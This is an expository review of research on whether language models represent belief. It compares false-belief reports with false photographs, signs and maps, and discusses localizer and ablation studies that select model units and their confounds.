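"Vaguely remember" needs separate treatment because "remember that" is factive. If X is false, the user can't strictly remember that X, although she may seem to. A model that answers no could be following the meaning of the verb, but Nguyen and Salim count this answer as an error. "Am certain" has a large gap without being factive, but factivity might explain why "vaguely remember" keeps the largest gap, 27.1 points, after the instruction not to check facts. The 18 expressions don't include "know", which would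 be the obvious one to try next.

### From answers to activations

A wrong answer about a user's belief doesn't show that the model has failed to represent that belief. Without special instructions, the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B accepted only 33% of the false beliefs that users stated with "I believe". It accepted 96% when the prompt told it not to check facts, so the information about the user's belief must have been available to it without that instruction too.

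A right answer shows just as little, because "Do I believe that X?" repeats the sentence before it almost word for word, and a model can answer correctly by matching the two. In about 17% of the reasoning that Nguyen and Salim classified, the model did little more than point out the repetition. It could do the same with a made-up verb, as in "I flurb that X. Do I flurb that X?"

Nguyen and Salim found that in nine of ten models, the last token of the prompt attended significantly more to a false claim when the model went on to answer wrongly. They then reduced attention from the answer tokens to the claim. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy about false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while accuracy on whether the same kind of claim was true fell only from 83% to 80%, so the reduction didn't just make the model say yes more often. But it had little or no benefit in the other nine models, so attention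 to the claim is at most part of the explanation for the wrong answers.

Task confusion could also involve the router that Steele and colleagues found, a small set of directions that selects whether a model reads out a believed value or the real one. A question about the user's belief might set the router to read out the real value, but nobody appears to have tested this. Their stories state both a belief and a conflicting reality, whereas in KaBLE the model has to supply the reality from what it learned in training.

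The effect of "thinks" in the stories also has two possible explanations. The word might change what the model represents David as believing, or it might only bias the choice of location afterwards. A content probe could help to decide between them. A researcher would train it on the same stories, cut off before the final sentence, to predict where David believes the wine is. She would then apply it after "David thinks the wine is in the", in passages where he saw the move. If the probe still indicates the fridge while the model answers "garage", the word biases the answer after the model has represented David's belief. If the probe indicates the garage, the result is harder to interpret, because the new sentence may have disturbed the probe without changing the model's representation of his belief.

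In the behavioural results, adding the word "thinks" to a prompt has the same pattern of effects as Zhu and colleagues' joint direction: it improves answers about false beliefs and worsens answers about true ones. The direction may therefore carry no more information about a character's belief than the word does.

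## Signs, maps and photographs as comparisons for belief

"Thinks", "believes" and "knows" all attribute something to a mind, so swapping one for another can't show whether a direction responds specifically to minds. Testing that requires a *non-mental report*, which presents a claim without asserting that it is true or attributing it to a mind. For example, "The sign says the shop is open" can be true even when nobody believes the sign.

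Belief reports and non-mental reports share much of their logic. Leslie (1994), in *Pretending and believing*, divides a report of a mental state into an agent, her attitude, a part of the real situation and a description. In "Mother pretends that this banana is a telephone", the description is "it is a telephone", and the report doesn't imply that the banana is one. Contradictions arise only inside the description. "I pretend that the empty cup is full" is consistent, but "I pretend that the cup is both empty and full" describes an inconsistent pretence. "The sign says that the closed shop is open" works in the same way and, in Leslie's terms, lacks only the agent and her attitude. A language model could therefore have a mechanism for keeping descriptions separate from reality without representing minds.

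### The false-photograph task

Bert puts Rubber Duckie on a bed and takes a photograph. Ernie then moves the duck to the bathtub. An experimenter holds up the photograph with its back to a child and asks, "In the picture, where is Rubber Duckie?" The right answer is the bed.

Zaitchik-Samet devised this test, the *false-photograph task*, as a comparison for false-belief tasks. It appeared in *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task* (1989) and was published in 1990 under the name Zaitchik. Children below about four usually fail false-belief tasks, and some psychologists thought this was because such young children poorly understood how minds acquire beliefs. If so, the same children should find the photograph task easy. The table gives the percentages of correct answers in two of the experiments, where chance was 50%.

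| Question | 3-year-olds | 4-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Where does Walter think his marbles are? | 54% | 89% |
| In the picture, where is Rubber Duckie? | 46% | 67% |
| Which bag does Mr Dog think is in the box? | 30% | 80% |
| Which doll is lying on the mat in this picture? | 19% | 55% |

The photographs were no easier, and the four-year-olds found them harder. The 54% in the top row is an average of scores that rose sharply with age, from 10% for the five youngest children to 78% for the nine who were close to their fourth birthday.

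Forgetting doesn't explain the errors. In another experiment, four-year-olds first had to say where the object was now and where it had been when the picture was taken. All but one answered correctly, yet the group was right about the photograph 72% of the time and about the belief 94% of the time.

Another possibility was that the children lost track of two objects when a machine had acted on only one. Zaitchik-Samet tested this with a tube blocked by a rod. The child dropped in a toy, pulled the rod out so that the toy fell to the bottom, then put the rod back and added a second toy, which stayed at the top. Three-year-olds correctly said which toy was where 70% of the time in one experiment and 84% in another, well above the 25% expected by chance. The children's difficulty therefore seemed to be with representations, mental or not. *The neuroscience of theory of mind* (Saxe, 2006) also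 raises the possibility that what develops around this age is a general understanding of representations.

But similar average scores are weak evidence for a shared ability. Suppose 60% of children pass each task. If both tasks depend on one ability, the same 60% should pass both, but if they depend on unrelated abilities, only about 36% should. According to *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false* (Perner and Leekam, 2008), success on the photograph task is not associated with success on the false belief task.

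Tests of autistic children provided evidence that reasoning about false beliefs and reasoning about outdated pictures are separate abilities. Leslie and Thaiss (1992), in *Domain specificity in conceptual development*, found that these children had difficulty with false beliefs but did well on photographs and maps that no longer matched reality. A chart of the same data published by Macmillan shows that typically developing four-year-olds did better on beliefs than on pictures. A difference in task difficulty could explain either group's result alone, but not the opposite patterns in the two groups.

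Leslie explains the results with two mechanisms. One represents agents and their attitudes, and the other suppresses the obvious answer, the present state of affairs. On this account, three-year-olds can represent attitudes but can't yet suppress the obvious answer well, while autistic children can suppress it but are impaired in representing attitudes. Questions about photographs and beliefs both require a child to suppress the present state of affairs, but only questions about beliefs require her to represent an attitude.

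*Understanding photos, models, and beliefs* reports a related pattern, in which most autistic participants could use photographs and scale models, but fewer of them passed a false-belief task than participants with a learning disability did. These photograph and model tasks match the false-belief task less closely, because the photographs and models were accurate guides to a real place, so participants didn't have to set aside what they knew about the present.

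### The contrast in brain imaging

Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen, to look for brain regions that respond to stories about minds. They first compared false-belief stories with stories about hidden physical processes, such as a pot of water boiling dry overnight. The regions that responded more to the belief stories included part of the *temporo-parietal junction* (TPJ), towards the back of the brain on each side.

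Unlike the physical stories, false-belief stories also require the reader to represent something false, so a second experiment used photographs. In one story, someone photographs an apple on a branch, and the wind blows the apple down while the film is developing. Participants then chose whether the photograph shows the apple on the ground or on the branch.

Seven people took part in both experiments. Saxe and Kanwisher used the first experiment to locate each person's TPJ region and measured its response in the second. The signal rose by 1.6% for false beliefs and by 0.7% for false photographs. Participants took longer to answer the questions about photographs (2.8 seconds against 2.6), so harder questions don't explain the stronger response to beliefs. In another 14 people, the region responded no more to descriptions of people's height or clothing than to descriptions of objects, but it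 did respond more to stories about what people wanted.

These controls are better than most in research on language models. For instance, the stories about people's appearance separate the presence of a person from the presence of a mental state. But seven people is a small group, and 0.7%, though less than half of 1.6%, is not close to zero. The region also responds to desires, so it is at best specific to mental states in general rather than to belief.

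A detector for mental-state verbs could produce the same contrast, because the false-belief example that Saxe and Kanwisher print contains "believed" and its question contains "thinks", whereas the photograph question contains "shows". The printed example from the first experiment counts against this explanation because it has no mental-state verb. It describes a boy who spends hours tearing newspaper into strips for an art project, and whose mother throws the strips away while he is out.

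In *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, Mitchell also challenges the interpretation, arguing that the region responds when people redirect their attention too. But the responses to attention and to stories about minds peak 6 to 10 millimetres apart, so they may come from neighbouring regions.

### An old photograph isn't false

The photograph of Rubber Duckie on the bed remains accurate after the duck is moved, because it shows where the duck was when Bert pressed the button. But Walter's belief is about where his marbles are *now*, so it becomes false when his mother moves them. The photograph is more like a true belief about the past, such as "Anna believes that the cup was blue this morning."

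A signpost indicates how things are now. In the *false-sign task*, which Parkin introduced in a 1994 thesis, a sign might point to where an ice-cream van is parked. The van then drives somewhere else, but nobody turns the sign, and the child has to say where the sign shows the van to be. The sign is now false in the same way as the belief of someone who didn't see the van leave.

Perner and Leekam argue that this makes signs the proper comparison, and the choice affects the results. Children's success with false signs is strongly associated with their success with false beliefs. A related task with misleading signals also causes severe problems for autistic children, according to work by Bowler and colleagues that Perner and Leekam cite. The results with photographs had suggested a difficulty with minds in particular, but difficulty with misleading signals suggests something broader. (Researchers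 also dispute whether autism involves a deficit in theory of mind at all.)

Using signs as a comparison changed the imaging results too. In studies from 2006 and 2009, Perner, Aichhorn and colleagues compared stories about false beliefs, false signs and old photographs. The right TPJ responded more to beliefs than to signs, but the left responded about equally to both. With photographs as the only comparison, both sides would have seemed specific to mental states. Young (2010) still describes both sides as responding more to mental states than to false or outdated signs, maps and photographs. But that summary pools several studies and kinds of comparison, which may hide the difference between signs and photographs.

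Samuel, Cole and colleagues (2023) defend the photograph task in *Evidence for a Weak but Reliable Processing Advantage for False Beliefs*. They showed adults videos in which a woman puts a gift in one of two drawers and photographs it. After she leaves, a man takes the gift out and sometimes returns it to the other drawer. An icon then showed participants whether to indicate where the woman believes the gift is, where the photograph shows it or where it really is. Across four experiments with 136 people, participants answered 63 milliseconds faster about false beliefs than about "false" photographs (1,035 against 1,098). When the gift hadn't moved, they took about the same time to answer about beliefs and photographs.

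Samuel and colleagues accept that the photographs may be outdated rather than false, but they expect outdated things to be easier to think about than false ones, because an outdated photograph doesn't conflict with the present. If so, the comparison with photographs understates the advantage for beliefs. They also point out that people have more practice thinking about beliefs, which might explain such a small difference.

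That defence works reasonably well for response times, but it doesn't help determine what a brain region or a direction in a language model represents. A direction that responded to any false claim about the present would respond to Anna's false belief but not to an old photograph, so it would look specific to belief. The table lists the properties that each comparison shares with a belief about the present.

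| Sentence | Claim may differ from reality now | Claim concerns the present | Someone holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna believes that the cup is blue. | yes | yes | yes |
| The label says that the cup is blue. | yes | yes | no |
| In this morning's photograph, the cup is blue. | yes | no | no |
| Anna believes that the cup was blue this morning. | yes | no | yes |

For the cups, the label is the best single control, because it differs from Anna's belief only in having no believer. The photograph is a useful addition. If a direction responds to the belief and the label but not to the photograph, it probably marks claims about the present that may be wrong. If it responds to both of Anna's beliefs and to neither object, belief itself becomes a much better explanation. Paintings and films are like the photograph, since people don't normally take them to show how the cup is now.

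### Which subjects go with which verbs

Signs are hard to compare with believers in English because verbs like "believes" sound odd with a sign as their subject. The linguists Anand, Grimshaw and Hacquard distinguish verbs that accept a bearer of information as their subject from verbs that require someone with a mind. "The book says that whales are fish" is ordinary English, but "The book believes that whales are fish" is not. The same is true of signs, maps and labels, which also sound odd with "thinks", "doubts" and "knows".

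An experimenter therefore can't replace "Anna" with "the sign" and leave "believes" in place. Changing the verb to "says" for the sign creates a lexical confound, because the verb alone then distinguishes belief reports from non-mental ones. "According to" works with both, as in "According to Anna, the shop is open" and "According to the sign, the shop is open." But the version with Anna may report only what she said, not what she believes. A probe could also still detect the difference between a personal name and an object. Phrases such as "Anna's map says" reduce that last problem by putting the name into non-mental reports too.

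"Shows" can suggest that a claim is true, depending on what follows it. Before a noun, it means roughly "depicts", so "The map shows a bridge here, but the river washed it away" sounds normal. Before "that", it means something closer to "proves", so "The map shows that there is a bridge here, but there isn't" sounds much worse. Comparing "Anna believes that the bridge is open" with "The map shows that the bridge is open" therefore changes both the source of the claim and the commitment to its truth, and a direction that represented only truth could distinguish the two sentences.

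The wording "shows that" may have affected a 2015 experiment by Cohen, Sasaki and German, which Samuel and colleagues describe. Adults judged sentences such as "she thinks that the purse is in the left drawer" and "the note shows that the purse is in the left drawer". They were faster for thoughts than for notes when the content was false, but not reliably faster when it was true. Cohen and colleagues took this as evidence for a specialised mechanism, while Samuel and colleagues suggest that people are more used to hearing about false thoughts. The wording could also explain the result. Once the purse has moved, the sentence about the note seems to endorse something false, so readers may hesitate before accepting it, which they have no reason to do if the purse is still in the drawer. The later experiments used icons, which avoid this problem, and the advantage for beliefs was smaller.

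To separate the two contrasts, an experimenter can choose verbs from all four cells of this table.

| Source of the claim | Non-factive verb | Factive verb |
|---|---|---|
| Mental | Anna believes (thinks, is convinced) that … | Anna knows (realises) that … |
| Non-mental | The letter says (states) that … | The letter reveals that … |

"Reveals" fits the last cell because someone who says "The letter doesn't reveal that Anna sold her car" normally takes for granted that she sold it. "Shows that", like "proves that", is only veridical, meaning that "The letter shows that Anna sold her car" implies that she sold it, but the negated sentence doesn't.

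Suppose that each affirmative sentence adds a mind component and a truth component to the activations. Written as (mind, truth), "believes" is (1, 0), "knows" is (1, 1), "says" is (0, 0), and "reveals" and "shows that" are both (0, 1). Then

believes − shows that = (1, −1)

believes − says = (1, 0)

knows − reveals = (1, 0)

The first subtraction mixes the two contrasts, and the others isolate the mind component. Averaging the last two would reduce the influence of any one verb. The same four verbs also help interpret the difference between "knows" and "believes", which is (0, 1), the same as "reveals" minus "says". If a direction from the mental row separates the non-mental verbs equally well, it probably concerns truth and has little to do with knowledge.

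Real activations won't be this tidy. "Says" and "reveals" describe communication, unlike "believes" and "knows", so what looks like a mind component could instead represent the absence of communication.

### Hard cases

"Anna says that the shop is open" is a useful comparison because it is neither a belief report nor a non-mental report. It is about a person, but the verb describes something she does in public, and she may be lying. If a supposed belief direction responds as strongly to "Anna says" as to "Anna believes", it may respond to any claim with a human source. However, people usually say what they believe, so a good representation of belief should also respond somewhat to "Anna says". A story in which Anna knows that the shop is closed and lies about it rules out this explanation for the response.

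A diary is a poor control unless the story makes its content differ from what its owner believes. If Anna wrote "the cup is blue" in her diary a minute ago, a reader will infer that she believes it. If she wrote it last year and has since watched someone repaint the cup, the diary and her belief differ. But a dated entry describes the day she wrote it, so the old entry is outdated, like an old photograph, rather than false. A label still attached to the cup works better because readers take it to describe the cup's present color, so repainting the cup makes it false.

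Philosophers disagree about what makes "The company believes that demand will fall" true. It might be shorthand for what the directors believe, or the company might have its own beliefs, which arise from its decision-making procedures. A researcher can't label the sentence without taking a side, so it doesn't belong in the data used to find or evaluate a direction. She could still apply the direction to it afterwards out of curiosity.

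Most speakers use "thinks" figuratively in "The thermostat thinks it's 30 degrees in here", although the computer scientist John McCarthy argued in 1979 that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. On either view, the sentence explains why the heating stays off in a cold room, just as a false belief explains what a person does. A strong response to the sentence is therefore hard to interpret, because the representation being tested might only detect the word "thinks", or it might represent belief and reflect the speaker's way of describing the device. A weak response is more informative, because it would count against the first explanation. The natural comparison is "The thermostat reads 30 degrees", which keeps the device and the false temperature but has no verb of thinking.

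### Does a sign carry its author's belief?

Someone might object that signs depend on minds. A shopkeeper turned the sign to "open" because she believed the shop was open, and its words mean something only because people use them. On this view, "The sign says the shop is open" is an indirect belief report, and a direction that responds to it could still be specific to belief.

English words get their meanings from how speakers use them, but that doesn't make the sentence a belief report, because nobody has to believe this particular claim. The shopkeeper's own belief can easily differ from what her sign says. Suppose that Mei locks up, turns the sign to "closed" and goes home, and the wind then blows it round to "open". The sign now says that the shop is open, although Mei believes that it is closed and nobody has ever believed that it is open tonight. A misprinted label or a stopped clock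 would show the same thing.

The objection does make ordinary signs harder to interpret. Readers who see an "open" sign will often infer that the shopkeeper thinks the shop is open, and a language model may do the same. A direction specific to belief could then respond to the sign through that inference, though probably less strongly than to a statement of Mei's belief. In the story about the wind, readers would instead infer that the shopkeeper thinks the shop is closed, so a content probe that tracks the shopkeeper's belief should indicate "closed" and one that tracks the sign should indicate "open". If a frame probe responds to this sign as strongly as to a belief report, the shopkeeper's belief can't be the reason.

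## Model units selected by comparing false-belief and false-photograph stories

Neuroscientists compare false-belief stories with false-photograph stories to find brain regions that respond to minds. Researchers have since used the same comparison to select units in language models, which they can then switch off, unlike regions of a volunteer's brain. Of three studies that tried this, the first found that the selected units mattered for questions about beliefs in some models but not in others, the second found no evidence that they mattered, and the third found a small effect.

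### The localizer method

A *localizer* is an experiment that finds where in a brain a function seems to take place. In a language model, researchers use it to look for *units*, the individual numbers in the vector that a layer outputs. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in total.

1. The researcher gives the model the false-belief stories and the false-photograph stories, one at a time, and records every unit's activation.
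2. She reduces each unit's activations to one number per story, either by averaging over all the tokens or by using only the last token before the answer.
3. For each unit, she computes a *t statistic*, which compares the unit's average activation on the two kinds of story with how much it varies from story to story.
4. She selects the units with the highest *t*, usually the top 1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, this is 1,310 units.
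5. She sets the selected units to zero (a crude form of ablation) while the model answers new questions about beliefs.
6. She does the same with an equal number of control units and compares the damage.

The formula in step 3 is

*t* = (*m*_B − *m*_P) / √(*s*_B²/*n*_B + *s*_P²/*n*_P),

where *m* is the unit's average activation, *s* is its standard deviation, *n* is the number of stories, and B and P stand for belief and photograph. Suppose a unit averages 0.8 on belief stories and 0.3 on photograph stories, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on both. With ten stories of each kind, *t* is 2.2. With 100 of each, it is 7.1, because the same difference is much less likely to be an accident of the stories chosen.

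The last step is essential because zeroing 1% of a model's units can do harm whatever those units represent.

### The first test on language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues were the first to use the localizer on language models, in *The LLM Language Network* (2025; early version released in November 2024). They were mainly interested in language, so they began by comparing sentences with strings of made-up words. In Llama-2-7B, removing the units this comparison selected cut the average score on three language benchmarks from 72.4% to 40.4%, while removing random units lowered it only to 70.9%.

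They then gave ten instruction-trained models, with up to 13 billion parameters, ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories from brain-imaging research. The table gives accuracy on the 231 false-belief questions from ToMi, the benchmark of stories about moved objects. The figures for random units are averages over three draws.

| Model | Intact | Selected units removed | Random units removed |
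|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 78.8% | 62.8% | 72.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 63.6% | 49.4% | 59.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 79.2% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 50.7% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.8% | 93.5% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.8% | 77.1% | 46.9% |
| Average of all ten models | 61.7% | 50.9% | 53.8% |

AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that four of the ten models have specialised units for social reasoning. But they identified those four by their results, so the average effect across them is bound to look strong. Across all ten models, removing the selected units lowered scores by only about 3 points more than removing random ones.

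Removing the units hardly changed average accuracy on true-belief questions (68.1% to 69.0%). The units may be needed for false beliefs in particular, but a model that became more likely to name the object's present location would also do worse on false beliefs and no worse on true ones. This seems to have happened in Phi-3.5-Mini, whose true-belief accuracy rose from 86.4% to 98.5% as its false-belief accuracy fell sharply. Removing random units had almost the same effect in that model.

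### Units selected with arithmetic

In a follow-up study, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used the same ten stories of each kind on more models. They tested 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters, including 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. They tested the vision-language models only on mathematics problems with images, so the results on belief come from the 11 language models. These answered false-belief questions from ToMi and two other benchmarks, one with longer stories and one with conversations that characters join and leave.

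Jamaa and colleagues removed the selected 1% of units and compared the damage with that from two controls, which were removing randomly drawn units (15 draws) and removing the "bottom" units, those with the lowest *t*. Removing the selected units did not do significantly more damage than either control.

They also selected units by comparing hard sums (numbers from 100 to 200) with easy ones (numbers from 1 to 20). Removing these units hurt performance on all three belief benchmarks more than removing the units selected with the belief stories. The sums don't involve minds, so a drop in performance on belief questions can't by itself show that the removed units represent belief. Removing units that help a model follow any demanding question would have the same effect.

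The method also failed on arithmetic. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, ablating the bottom units reduced performance significantly more than ablating the units selected with the sums.

### A larger set of stories

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) suspected in *On Emergent Social World Models* that earlier work had used too few stories. They had GPT-5 write 1,400 new ones, 100 for each of 14 conditions, using stories from brain-imaging studies as examples. One collection compares stories about false beliefs and desires with stories about outdated pictures, descriptions of people, descriptions of other things and hidden physical causes. The others are about irony and deception, economic games, and decisions that harm someone.

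They used these collections, separately and combined, to select up to 1% of the units in 20 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. As controls, they removed the units whose *t* was closest to zero. They tested the models on tasks about mental states and on *pragmatic* tasks, which require understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as in irony. The table gives averages over all the models and selection methods. The coefficients are in log-odds. Positive values mean a loss of accuracy in the first, third and fifth rows and a greater loss in the others.

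| Comparison | Coefficient | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to mental-state tasks | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Extra damage compared with control units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Damage to pragmatic tasks | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Extra damage compared with control units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Damage to tests of grammar and simple inference | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Damage to pragmatic tasks beyond damage to those tests | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

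Tsvilodub and colleagues call an effect "credible" if its interval excludes zero, as the first four do. But the effects are small. For a model with 70% accuracy on mental-state tasks, removing the selected units would reduce accuracy to about 64.5%, and removing the control units would reduce it to about 66%. Most of the drop therefore doesn't depend on what the units were selected for. The last row leaves open whether the selected units matter more for pragmatic tasks than for ordinary language.

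The averages hide large differences between the collections.

| Stories used to select units | Extra damage to mental-state tasks compared with control units | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Economic games | 0.49 | 0.36 to 0.61 |
| False beliefs and desires | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.40 |
| Irony and deception | −0.05 | −0.19 to 0.08 |
| Harmful decisions | −0.11 | −0.24 to 0.02 |
| All the stories together | −0.05 | −0.19 to 0.08 |

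The positive result comes from two collections. Using all 1,400 stories together caused no extra damage, so having many stories isn't enough.

### How the results can both hold

The paired *t*-test that Jamaa and colleagues used, with one difference per model, could easily miss an effect as small as the one Tsvilodub and colleagues found. Applied to the ten models of AlKhamissi and colleagues, that test gives *t* = 0.73 for the difference between selected and random units, which is far from significant. Without Qwen2.5-3B, where removing random units happened to do severe damage, *t* would be 3.9, which is clearly significant. Discarding a model because it changes the result would be wrong, but this shows how much one model can matter in a test with ten or eleven. Tsvilodub and colleagues instead fitted a regression to the separate results of 20 models on about 20 tasks each. This can detect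 smaller effects, but because it doesn't allow the effect to vary from model to model, it may understate the uncertainty about models outside the study.

The number of stories also affects which units are selected. With ten stories of each kind, about 2% of units with no real preference would reach a *t* of 2.2 by chance. In Llama-3.1-8B that is around 2,500 units, and only 1,310 are selected. A unit that reaches 2.2 because of a real but moderate preference for belief stories could therefore be left out in favor of units that scored higher by chance. With 100 stories of each kind, the same preference gives a *t* of 7.1, which almost no unit would reach by chance. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the small number of stories may explain why their selected units were scattered across the layers.

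The two studies also differ in which units count as controls. The units with the lowest *t* still distinguish the two kinds of story, because a strongly negative *t* means that a unit is more active on photograph stories than on belief stories. Jamaa and colleagues treat such units as controls, but Tsvilodub and colleagues rank units by the absolute value of *t*, so they could select the same units. It is therefore not surprising that the bottom units did a lot of damage. This doesn't explain why the selected units did no better than random ones, but chance selection and the weak test might.

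Finally, Jamaa and colleagues scored the letter each model wrote as its answer, whereas the other two studies compared the probabilities of the possible answers. A damaged model may fail to produce a letter even when it still gives the right answer the highest probability, which adds noise to the comparison.

### Stories about people

Even a large and reliable effect wouldn't show that the selected units represent belief, because the two kinds of story differ in other ways. In one false-belief story that AlKhamissi and colleagues used, the Garcia family leaves a game early, expecting rain to postpone it, and misses the final score. The question is whether they arrive home "believing" that the score is 5–3. In one photograph story, books from the early 1900s record a country's economic success, and a plague then ruins the economy. The question is what the novels "portray".

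The first story has people, a surname, a journey and two words for mental states. The second has no individual people, and Jamaa and colleagues describe the photograph stories in general as having no human agents. A unit that responds to people would therefore get a high *t*. Removing it might well damage answers about beliefs, since every belief question is about a person. The ablation therefore can't rule out that the selected units respond to people rather than to beliefs.

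Photograph stories don't need to have this flaw. The one about Rubber Duckie has both Bert and Ernie in it. Another remedy is to add a control with people but no false beliefs, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did. In one of their descriptions, Nora wears a yellow raincoat and black boots, and the question asks for the colour of the raincoat. (The control isn't perfectly free of mental states, since the story calls this her "favorite outfit".)

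Whether the extra control helps depends on how it is used to select units. *Simple* selection pools all the belief and desire stories and compares them with all four kinds of control pooled together. *Conjunctive* selection compares each kind of target story with each kind of control separately and keeps the lowest *t*, so a unit has to pass every comparison. Suppose one unit responds to people and another to mental states. Each has an average activation of 1 when its feature is present and 0 when it is absent, with a standard deviation of 1 within each kind of story. If the descriptions of people are the only controls that mention anyone, the expected scores are roughly these:

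| Unit responds to | Simple selection | False beliefs against pictures | False beliefs against descriptions of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.4 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Mental states | 11.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Simple selection could still choose the unit for people, because three of the four controls don't mention people. Conjunctive selection would reject it because of the last column.

In the real models, the two methods shared about half of their selected units, and the difference in damage between them wasn't credible. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since conjunctive selection, the stricter method, should have done clearly less damage if units for people had caused most of it. Relative to the control units, simple selection did 0.10 more damage than conjunctive selection, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.23. The upper end is nearly as large as the whole effect of simple selection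 for this collection, so units for people could still account for much of that effect. The conjunctive selections were also less reproducible. When Tsvilodub and colleagues repeatedly held back a tenth of the stories, the selected units distinguished the held-back targets from the controls in only five to seven of ten attempts, compared with at least eight for simple selection on the same collection.

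Conjunctive selection requires a unit to respond to both false beliefs and desires. It can therefore find units that respond to mental states in general, but it would reject a unit that responded only to belief.

The economic games control for the presence of people more directly, because each pair of items has the same story. Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes the offer to 1 euro and Ben rejects it. One version ends "Ben evidently believes that" and the other "Ben will now have". Both versions involve the same people, so their presence can't explain the largest effect in the study. But the researchers recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, where the wording differs. A unit could separate the two versions by detecting "believes", or by predicting that a clause comes next instead of a sum of money. If these units process grammar, that would also help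 explain why removing them credibly lowered performance on the tests of grammar and simple inference, which removing no other selection did.

### Keeping track of objects

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested 13 of the models on *entity tracking*, in which the model is given a description of several boxes and has to identify what one of them contains. Removing the units selected with the false-belief collection or the economic games lowered performance about as much on this test as on the tasks about minds. For most of the selections, removing the units lowered performance on entity tracking more than on any other task. The effect on analogies was smaller or less consistent, so the units aren't equally important for every kind of reasoning.

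This result is hard to reconcile with belief-specific units, since a task about boxes involves no beliefs. Someone who reads that Tom left his keys in a bowl and Mia moved them to a drawer has to keep track of the keys before working out where Tom will look. Descriptions of raincoats and penguins require no such tracking, so simple selection could favour units that do it. Conjunctive selection should be less vulnerable, because the stories about outdated pictures also describe a change. In one, a bus route's departure time changes but the old printed schedules stay in circulation, which makes them more like false signs than old photographs. But removing the conjunctively selected units also damaged entity tracking more than the tasks about minds. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that understanding minds and speakers may rely partly on a shared mechanism for tracking entities.

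### Selecting units by their effect on the answer

A unit can differ greatly between two kinds of story without influencing the answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, instead select units by estimating their effect. Each of their items has two versions with different correct answers, such as "Ali just won the competition" and "Ali just lost", followed by a question about how Ali feels. A unit's score is

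(activation in the original − activation in the alternative) × gradient,

where the gradient measures how strongly a small change in the unit would affect the model's preference between the two answers. Both versions mention Ali, so a unit that only detects people should have the same activation in each and score zero.

In their main experiments, Han and colleagues also replace each selected unit's activation with its value from the other version of the item, instead of setting it to zero. This keeps the activation within its normal range. A unit may never be near zero in normal use, so setting it to zero can disrupt the model whatever the unit does. This might explain results like the one for random units in Qwen2.5-3B.

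In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, removing the units selected with one social task lowered accuracy by 7.9% on other social tasks and by 2.0% on language, formal and physical reasoning tasks. The within-domain drop was smaller for social tasks than for the other three domains (it was 16.0% for physical reasoning and 32.0% for formal reasoning), but it was about four times the drop outside the domain, a much clearer separation than the photograph comparison has produced.

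Social tasks share vocabulary, including words for people and feelings, which might make them rely on the same units. To test this, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on GPT-2, an old model that represents the meanings of such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its units separated language from reasoning, but not social reasoning from physical or formal reasoning. Shared vocabulary alone therefore doesn't seem to separate social reasoning from the other kinds, although GPT-2 may represent these words less richly than the larger models do.

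Most of the nine social tasks concern emotions, relationships and norms. Only one includes questions about what someone believes, and none includes questions about a photograph or a sign, so the units could support social reasoning in general without being specific to belief. A written version of the gift videos that Samuel and colleagues used would be a good addition. The question could be either where the woman thinks the gift is or where her photograph shows it, with the same people and events in both cases.

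## Whether belief reports and non-mental reports share one mechanism

False-belief stories and photograph stories differ in so many ways that a unit can separate them without representing belief. "Anna believes the cup is green" and "In the painting, the cup is green" differ only in their opening words. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele and colleagues used sentences like these to test whether a language model treats belief the same way as paintings, possibilities and the past. In three models of about 3 billion parameters, directions that controlled answers about one of these frames also controlled answers about the others. But the main experiments compared each frame only with reality, not with another frame, which limits what they can show about belief.

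### One operation or several

The question comes from a dispute in linguistics. In Gilles Fauconnier's theory, a *mental space* is a small, partial collection of things and relations that people set up as they talk. *Mental Spaces* gives the example of someone climbing Mount Rainier. A speaker can set up the same scene to report a past event, consider what would have followed if it had happened, state what Max believes, or describe a picture or a novel. In this theory, phrases such as "Max believes" and "maybe" are *space builders*, which all have the same function of setting up a mental space.

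Steele and colleagues contrast this with formal semantics, the branch of linguistics that uses logic to state when sentences are true. Formal semantics gives each frame its own rule. Roughly, "Anna believes the cup is blue" is true if the cup is blue in every possible world that fits her beliefs. A hypothetical sentence concerns the worlds most like ours in which its "if" clause is true, and a past-tense sentence concerns an earlier time in the same world.

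Formal semantics is compatible with a shared mechanism for belief reports and non-mental reports. In lecture notes on the subject, von Fintel and Heim present belief, possibility, hypotheticals, fiction and tense as cases of *displacement*, in which a phrase shifts the world or time that determines whether the rest of the sentence is true. "In the world of Sherlock Holmes, a detective lives at 221B Baker Street" is true because a detective does live there in the world of the stories. Someone who accepts this account could expect one mechanism for shifting, with different settings for belief and fiction, so finding such a mechanism in a language model would be little evidence against formal semantics.

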